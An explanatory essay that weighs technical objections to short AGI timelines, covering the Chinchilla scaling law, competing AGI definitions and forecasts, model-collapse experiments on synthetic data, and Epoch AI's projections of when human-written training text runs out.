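# Technical objections to short AI timelines: synthetic data, hallucination and the limits of deep learning

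## What short timelines claim and what an objection must show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do almost all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts the likely date within about five years. Timelines have become much shorter. In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

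Most technical objections to short timelines concern how present systems learn. Some critics argue that models get worse when they train on text that other models wrote. Others hold that language models will always state falsehoods with confidence, or that enlarging them will never produce general intelligence. These objections are hard to judge without knowing how companies build language models.

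### How companies build a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software splits the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and the model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

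The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, engineers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the error and equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Nobody has to label the text with facts or grammar, because the model learns them to the extent that they help with prediction.

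A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question. Companies therefore train it further on example conversations, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can grade the attempts, as with code that must pass a set of tests. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned through RL to write out long intermediate work before it answers. Longer work usually helps on hard problems, so a company can improve accuracy by using more computing power when the model answers, as well as during training. Most current products add a harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

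Pretraining traditionally uses text that people wrote, whereas in RL the model produces the text and only the task and the score come from outside. This difference matters a good deal for the objections.

### The scaling law

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data or computing power without changing the basic method. Companies have spent so heavily on it because the returns to pretraining follow a fairly regular curve. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss with one formula:

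L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier text does not fully determine the next word. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

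Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The data penalty is roughly twice the size penalty. With infinitely many parameters and the same text, the loss would fall only to 1.85. Halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, redid the fit in 2024 and got a larger exponent for data, which lowers that factor to between six and seven.

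The objections about data concern D, the number of training tokens. If people have written only so much usable text, D eventually stops growing and B/D^b becomes a floor on the loss. Synthetic data, text that a model produces, is the obvious way to keep D growing. But D is only a count of tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to ordinary human text. Whether a generated token helps as much as a human one, or even makes the model worse, is a separate empirical question.

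The law also covers less than people often assume. It describes pretraining, so it has no term for RL or for computing power used at answer time. L measures only prediction error, and there is no accepted formula for working out from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can run a laboratory or tends to tell the truth.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzle tests, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By this definition, skill gained through enormous amounts of practice is little evidence of intelligence.

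The most demanding of the three belongs to a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. There AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post words it differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which doesn't help.)

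A system could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. If an AI took over most paid work by value but remained incompetent at law, it would meet OpenAI's definition but not the Institute's. An AI that cheaply mastered every office job after practising each one millions of times might meet both but not Chollet's.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system learns, and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. That result depended on a special harness, and with the standard one Astra scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations and that, by OpenAI's own figures, it scored 41.4% on multistep business workflows.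 The launch is therefore strong evidence for short timelines if the claim is about learning efficiency, but rather weak evidence if it is about paid work.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people would later date AGI to about this time, perhaps to Astra itself. Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the ARC tests, called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

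Wording can shift a forecast by decades even when the respondents stay the same. In a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, notes that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure what causes the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so at least one of the two answers probably deserves little weight.

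### The case for short timelines, and the forecasts

The case for short timelines rests on trends that have continued so far, and it doesn't require any new idea. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers: pretraining, RL, computing power used at answer time, and the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent able to carry out long tasks. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. People who predicted a slowdown have mostly been wrong. Todd was more bullish than most members of his forecasting panel, yet he expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, only in 2030; by September 2026 the best score was 94%. Models also complete much longer software tasks than they did a year ago, and AI now does part of the work of AI research,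 which may speed up further progress. Todd grants that large effects on GDP and employment have yet to appear, which he and most other forecasters expected.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of AGI forecasts. Its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), covers two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. Metaculus forecasts a different event, defined in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) by four conditions, which include a long adversarial conversation test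 and the assembly of a model car by robot.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI, on the same assumption | 35–65% before 2028 |
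| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Institute's medians assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes them a little earlier than they would otherwise be. The experts' answers imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus event too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too loose, because a system could meet all the conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

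Only the November forecast takes account of the autumn's major news. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters had not expected this. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. They reasonably responded by moving their dates forward, but a model that missed by so much three months earlier is weak support for the new dates. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors, though they doubt that any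 would overturn the conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The commentator Zvi took the METR report seriously but didn't go as far. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader objection. Using data from inside the companies, he calculates that models reach 80% success only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below what benchmark trends would predict. He also objects that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence in its report, so outsiders can't check the estimate that influenced others.

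### Four questions for every objection

An objection can be correct without refuting any of these dates. The simplest data objection, that people have written only a limited amount of text, illustrates what else an objection needs.

An objection must show that its effect is real under its stated conditions. For the objection that training data is limited, this follows almost by algebra. If the amount of data, D, is fixed in the scaling law, the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b, however large the model grows. Other objections rest on an experiment or a proof, so testing them requires checking what the experimenters did or what the proof assumes.

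The next question is whether those conditions hold for frontier systems, the most capable ones companies are building now. The algebra assumes that a model improves only through pretraining on a fixed stock of text. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own training text, so the floor under L need not limit the model's ability.

An objection must address whether the problem it identifies shrinks with scale or known remedies. For a shortage of text, the main remedy is synthetic data, and the dispute is largely about how well it works and in which subjects. A remedy that needs a program to check the answers may help a lot in mathematics but little in history.

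The hardest of the four questions, and one that critics often skip, is whether an effect that stays would delay AGI. In a simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, that full automation of coding corresponds to a factor of 20, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. If a lack of good data doubled the doubling time to ten months, the date would move to early 2030. On these assumptions, halving the pace of progress delays full automation of coding by less than two years, so an objection meant to rule out short timelines has to show a much larger slowdown, or show that progress stops before the threshold. In the same post, Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines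 "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents held that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI, but even that view gives no date without an estimate of how long the missing idea will take to find.

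## The model collapse experiment of 2024

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024, is the best-known evidence that synthetic data can make models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on text that an earlier version had written, used the new model to write more text, and repeated this for nine generations. Later models predicted human text less well and eventually wrote nonsense. The researchers call this model collapse and define it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training set.

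"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" separates an early stage of collapse, when a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, when its output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less. The researchers worried that companies could unintentionally repeat the experiment if models write more and more of the web pages that developers use for pretraining.

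### Why rare cases disappear first

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error. Statistical approximation error, which they consider the main one, comes from finite samples, which may miss rare events. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the true distribution, as a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from bias in the method that adjusts the parameters. A more expressive model can also copy the noise in its sample more faithfully, so it isn't automatically safer.

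Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model learns word frequencies perfectly from its training text and then generates 1,000 words for its successor. A word with a frequency of 1% has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing. For a word with a frequency of 0.1%, the chance is 37%. If a word doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never returns. The frequencies of the remaining words drift randomly until, after enough generations, only one word is left. Each word's chance of being the last one left equals its original frequency.

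A larger sample delays this but does not prevent it, because rarer words are still at risk. In a sample of a million words, a word with a frequency of one in a million again has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation.

Measurements that vary continuously behave in a similar way. Take a Gaussian, the ordinary bell curve, with variance V. Draw M samples from it and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then discard the samples, draw M new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat. The fitted variance measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. It therefore comes out slightly too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After t generations the expected variance is

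V × (1 − 1/M)^t

With M = 100, each generation loses 1%. About 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a slightly different estimate of the variance, which divides by M − 1 instead of M and so removes the shrinkage on average. The curve still collapses, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors almost always ends near zero. In a few runs the variance grows very large, which keeps the average from falling. With M = 100, a typical run has only about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, since each fit adds a new error to those from earlier generations.

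These calculations assume that each generation learns only from the one before it. The general framework in the *Nature* paper allows a share of original data at every step, but the theorems set that share to zero.

### The language-model runs

For the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Fine-tuning on this real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that predicting the next token is on average as hard as picking one of 34 equally likely options.

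To produce the next training set, the researchers cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on it, then used that model to generate a dataset for its successor. Human text entered every round, but only as prompts. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds, under two conditions.

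One condition kept no original training data and used five passes over each dataset. Perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. The paper's wording is loose, but it most likely means a rise from 34 to between 54 and 62. The other condition mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation and used ten passes, and the paper reports only minor degradation. Because the number of passes also differed, the original data may not explain all of the improvement. Even the worst runs stayed far below the starting perplexity of 115, so the models still learned part of the task from generated text.

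The decline looks worse in the models' sample text than in the numbers. One prompt was a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The model trained on real data continued with muddled but relevant sentences about Revival architecture. The first generation after it mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, the fifth produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. To test whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

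The researchers also scored the generated text with the first model. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to more and more of the text, which fits the loss of rare cases. But the later models also produced a growing number of errors, in sequences that the first model would almost never have produced.

It is less clear how much this result applies to pretraining. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily repeat it with larger models and without fine-tuning, but they didn't run that experiment, citing its carbon emissions. Their use of beam search to generate text also probably made the collapse worse. Beam search keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, so the generated data loses rare text by design as well as by chance.

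### What happens if the old data stay

Deleting the human data after the first generation is a poor model of the web, because old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this "replace" procedure with one that keeps the original data and adds each generation's data to it.

Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, each with random noise of variance σ² in its answer. It then labels examples for the next model, with fresh noise of the same size. The first model's expected error is E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1), and after n generations the errors are

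replacing: E₁ × n

accumulating: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first error if the data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. Error grows more slowly with accumulation because generation i supplies only 1/i of the training data. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much as it would if the data were replaced, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

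Accumulated datasets are also larger, but their size alone does not explain the result, so the old data matter. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, who had proved the formula for replacement, pointed to the case where each dataset grows to the same size as the accumulated one but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then follows 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which reaches 2.9 after ten generations and keeps growing slowly.

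Gerstgrasser and colleagues then pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and repeated the process under both procedures. The table gives the loss on test stories, where lower is better. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At 1.0 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0.3 it picks the most likely tokens much more often.

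| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

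All rows except the second use temperature 1.0. Replacement made every model worse, and accumulation made every model slightly better. The low-temperature row is the most informative for judging the *Nature* experiment because low temperature, like beam search, cuts off unlikely text during generation. This caused a far larger loss than random sampling did.

One reason for caution is that the accumulating models received more training steps each time, which could explain some of their improvement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment used no human text. And accumulation didn't fully protect an image model that the same team trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose, though more slowly, and glasses and accessories became rare in the pictures it generated, which looks like early collapse by the *Nature* definition.

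In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the comparison on the kinds of task that had made collapse famous: fitting Gaussians, estimating smooth densities, and fine-tuning language models, in this case Google's Gemma 2 on the HelpSteer2 dataset. In all three, models collapsed when data were replaced and stayed stable when data accumulated. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with M samples per generation, accumulating data multiplies the expected variance at generation t by 1 − 1/(M × t²). With 100 samples per generation, about 98% of the variance survives indefinitely, compared with 37% after 100 generations of replacement.

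Under accumulation, the training set grows without limit, but computing budgets may not. Kazdan and colleagues tested a third procedure, in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds equally to the pool, only a tenth of the tenth model's training data is real. Test error rose faster than under full accumulation and more slowly than under replacement. Their abstract describes "slow and gradual" degradation, while several of the same researchers wrote in a later paper that the loss appears to stabilise but that nobody has proved this. This procedure is probably the closest of the three to commercial pretraining, but the theoretical results for it are the weakest.

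They also found that a small amount of synthetic data lowered the test loss when real data were scarce, but that any amount raised it when real data were plentiful.

### Whether more data still help

A bounded error can still be a bad result for scaling. After ten generations of accumulation in the regression above, the model has ten times as much data as the first one but 1.55 times the error. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues rules out error that grows without limit, but in its setting, adding generated data still makes the model less accurate than using the original real data alone.

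Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, turn this into a general objection. They also study linear regression, but they train a single model on a mixture of real and synthetic examples and let the total amount of data grow. When the number of examples is large, the error on real data is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the share that are synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers deviate from the real ones. Adding data shrinks only the first term, so the error levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because with enough real data the best weight for them tends to zero.

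According to the abstract, a synthetic share as low as 1% can stop larger training sets from helping. *Context Collapse* (2026), a later paper on a related effect, cites the figure as 0.1%. Neither number is a threshold, since the formula gives a floor on the error for any share above zero. That floor can be very low, so scaling may stop helping only after further gains would be too small to notice. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 10% share puts the floor at 0.01, and ordinary sampling error falls to that level at about 100 examples per input. A 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, which takes about 10,000 examples per input to reach.

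The formula also depends on a broad meaning of "synthetic". Dohmatob and colleagues apply the word to any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human text full of errors would count. They hold c² fixed while the amount of data grows. If generators improve, or someone removes their mistakes, c² falls and the floor falls with it.

To test the idea on language, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories, had it write new ones, and trained further models on mixtures of the two. Even moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional tokens. The researchers expect the curves to flatten eventually, but they saw no clear plateau in these runs. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. When trained on synthetic stories alone, larger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse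 above about 30 billion.

The two teams are therefore mostly answering different questions, and both results can hold at once. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors grow without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether adding data keeps reducing them. The second question matters more for timelines because the case for AGI within a few years depends on continued improvement, not just stability.

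### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data, and require it to rise catastrophically, to rise at all, or to grow without limit. Four concern the shape of the model's output: its variance falls to zero, distinct groups of data merge or vanish, rare cases disappear, or invented data appear. The last is a change in the scaling law, so that additional data improve the model less than before.

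The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues find similar confusion in the 2023 version of the *Nature* paper. Its Gaussian theorem shows the distance from the original curve growing without limit. This happens because the mean drifts, though a reader would naturally attribute it to the vanishing tails. In that version's language-model runs, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5–50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues count this as collapse only in the sense that the models began to invent text that the original would never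 have produced. The criticism seems fair, although a lasting perplexity increase of up to 50% is still harmful.

They also calculate how long total collapse would take. In the word-frequency example, the expected number of generations until a single word remains grows with the size of the sample. They estimate that there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, so it would take trillions of successive models before anyone noticed total collapse beginning. By this calculation total collapse is not a practical concern, but a fact that appears only once in the training data can still disappear in the first generation, however large the dataset is.

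They forecast no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error as long as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. They expect models to lose some rare data but can't say how much or how quickly, and they leave open whether scaling laws will change. These judgements depend on how realistic they consider each study, and they aren't independent, since several of them had also worked on the accumulation papers. Their assessment also left the terminology unsettled. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which reuses the *Nature* design, notes that the field still has no general definition.

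Rare cases could matter a good deal for AGI. Average loss depends mostly on common text, so a model could improve on average while it became less accurate about obscure diseases or little-used programming languages. Much of what a specialist knows is rare in ordinary text, so this decline would delay AGI more under the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition than under OpenAI's.

### Generated text on the web

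Whether any of this affects frontier models depends on what they train on. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues cite him for the estimate that ChatGPT alone produces a thousandth of all the words humanity produces daily. This estimate is a poor guide to the web in 2026 because it is more than two years old and covers only one company. It also compares all generated words, many of which stay in private conversations, with everything people say and write, of which web pages are a small and unusual part. The generated share of new web pages could be far higher than a thousandth.

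AI-generated text also makes up a different share of training sets than of new web pages. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already have web crawls from before ChatGPT. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, so developers have been adding data on a large scale. They also filter generated text before training on it, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that an outside check, by a person or a better model, can prevent collapse altogether.

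But old crawls contain nothing about later events, new software or recent science, so in those areas a developer has to rely on pages that models may have written. Shumailov and colleagues foresaw a "first mover advantage" for companies that had collected human text early. How fast generated text grows may also matter. Some proofs that accumulating data prevents runaway error assume that models' output grows no faster than linearly. In an early experiment by Martínez and colleagues, an image model deteriorated even though its data accumulated, apparently because each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the whole existing pool.

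The language experiments described here used Wikipedia text, children's stories and a set of example answers, not a recent web crawl, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. A direct test would train identical models on equal amounts of web text from before and after the spread of chatbots, then compare them on new text known to be written by people. The progress of frontier models is only indirect evidence. These models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so generated web text hasn't stopped progress. But companies also improved their filters, used more computing power and expanded reinforcement learning over the same period, and any of these could hide a modest loss from worse web data.

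The number of generations also matters for the dates, because a company that pretrains a new base model about once a year would produce only about five in a five-year timeline. Five generations would be enough to do serious damage under full replacement, since the 9-million-parameter model's loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth. Under accumulation, the regression error would reach 1.46 times its first value after five generations, and the language models in the same study didn't get worse. Collapse alone would push AGI beyond a short timeline only if developers threw away most of their old text or trained on a web full of poor generated text without checking it. A slower return on new data is much more plausible, and it would matter most if developers were also running out of human text.

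## The forecast that human text will run out

Developers have enlarged their training sets much faster than people write new text. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need all the usable text that people have made public. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to estimate when. Their 2024 revision puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens and gives an 80% chance that models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The median year is 2028, which falls well inside a short timeline.

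### How Epoch counted the text

Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages (plausible range 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion.

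Much of this text is junk. Judging from experiments on filtering, the researchers expect developers to be able to use between 10% and 40% of it without making the model noticeably worse, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied the result by between three and five, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. The 300 trillion is therefore an "effective" stock that includes repeats, and its 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (The charts in the full paper put it nearer 400 trillion.)

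For demand, they noted that the largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and that sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate a set becomes thirty times larger in 3.9 years. They averaged this with a projection based on computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of a fixed budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of C operations therefore calls for

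D = √(20 × C/6)

tokens. For C = 5 × 10^28, the level they expected in 2028, D is about 410 trillion. Many companies deliberately train a smaller model on more text, because a small model is cheaper to run, and this brings the date forward. With five times the efficient number of tokens per parameter, the stock lasts until 2027.

The forecast has already been wrong once. In 2022 the team predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. They had counted only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from books, papers and other curated sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised it again by a factor of two to five. The amount of text in the world had barely changed, but developers had learned to use more of it, and that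 could easily happen again.

### The date with 2026 figures

The 2024 estimate of the stock still appears to be Epoch AI's latest, but newer figures exist for demand. In Epoch's table, the largest well-documented training set grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. Epoch's long-run average growth rate for language models is higher, at 3.7-fold a year.

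Since then, published training sets have stopped growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its competitor Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot then built Kimi K2.5 by adding another 15 trillion, some from images and other media. If the largest set had kept growing 2.4-fold a year after Qwen3, it would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026.

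The next table starts from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in June 2026 and shows when a training set would equal the effective stock.

| Growth in training sets | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year | September 2027 | December 2028 | May 2030 |
| 3.7-fold a year | April 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| None, as in the past year | Never | Never | Never |

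The calculation from computing power gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, reaching 5 × 10^28 would take another 2.9 years, until about mid-2028. This assumes all the computing power goes into pretraining. Companies now use part of it for reinforcement learning, which would make the date later.

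So the original forecast holds up if growth resumes, but it is much less clear that growth will resume. The published figures are also incomplete, because the companies with the strongest models mostly keep theirs secret. Epoch's table does list 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it lists 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it, with no explanation for the difference.

It is hard to tell whether a shortage of text already constrains developers. A training set of 33 trillion tokens is below even the low estimate of usable text, so they haven't literally run out. But good text on particular subjects may already be scarce. DeepSeek's team favoured scientific papers and technical reports, and removed mass-produced machine-written pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. Moonshot's engineers rewrote some of their best text to use it more than once. Alternatively,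 developers may have found better uses for their money than adding more web pages.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests one reason why they might. The part of the loss that comes from limited data falls from about 0.067 at 33 trillion tokens to about 0.036 at 300 trillion, so training on the entire remaining stock would lower the loss by only about 0.03. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, and loss is only a rough guide to ability. Developers can also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens this could be equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in efficiently used computing power before progress levelled off.

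Private messages and closed social platforms contain perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but training on them would violate users' privacy, and the platforms belong to competing companies. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They don't expect existing images and video to prevent the shortage, because the stock is too small.

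### Repeating human text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much less a model gains from repeated text than from new text. Villalobos and colleagues summarize the results as showing that repetition could make up for removing as much as 75% of the text, and that many passes could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, each further pass lowers the model's loss by less than the one before.

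Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, show that this isn't true in general. They gave themselves only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power, to imitate a future in which text is the only scarce input. With standard settings, additional passes helped at first and then made the model worse, because it began to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Making the model larger eventually had the same effect. (Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed such runs, but left most of them out when they fitted their formula.)

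Kim and colleagues fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorisation harder. For their larger models they used about 30 times the usual value, and the loss then fell steadily as the models grew. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Models that start from different random parameters learn somewhat different things from the same text, so together they predict better than one large model.

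| Method, using 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition with standard settings | 3.75 | 1× |
| Repetition with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| The same, with ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17× |

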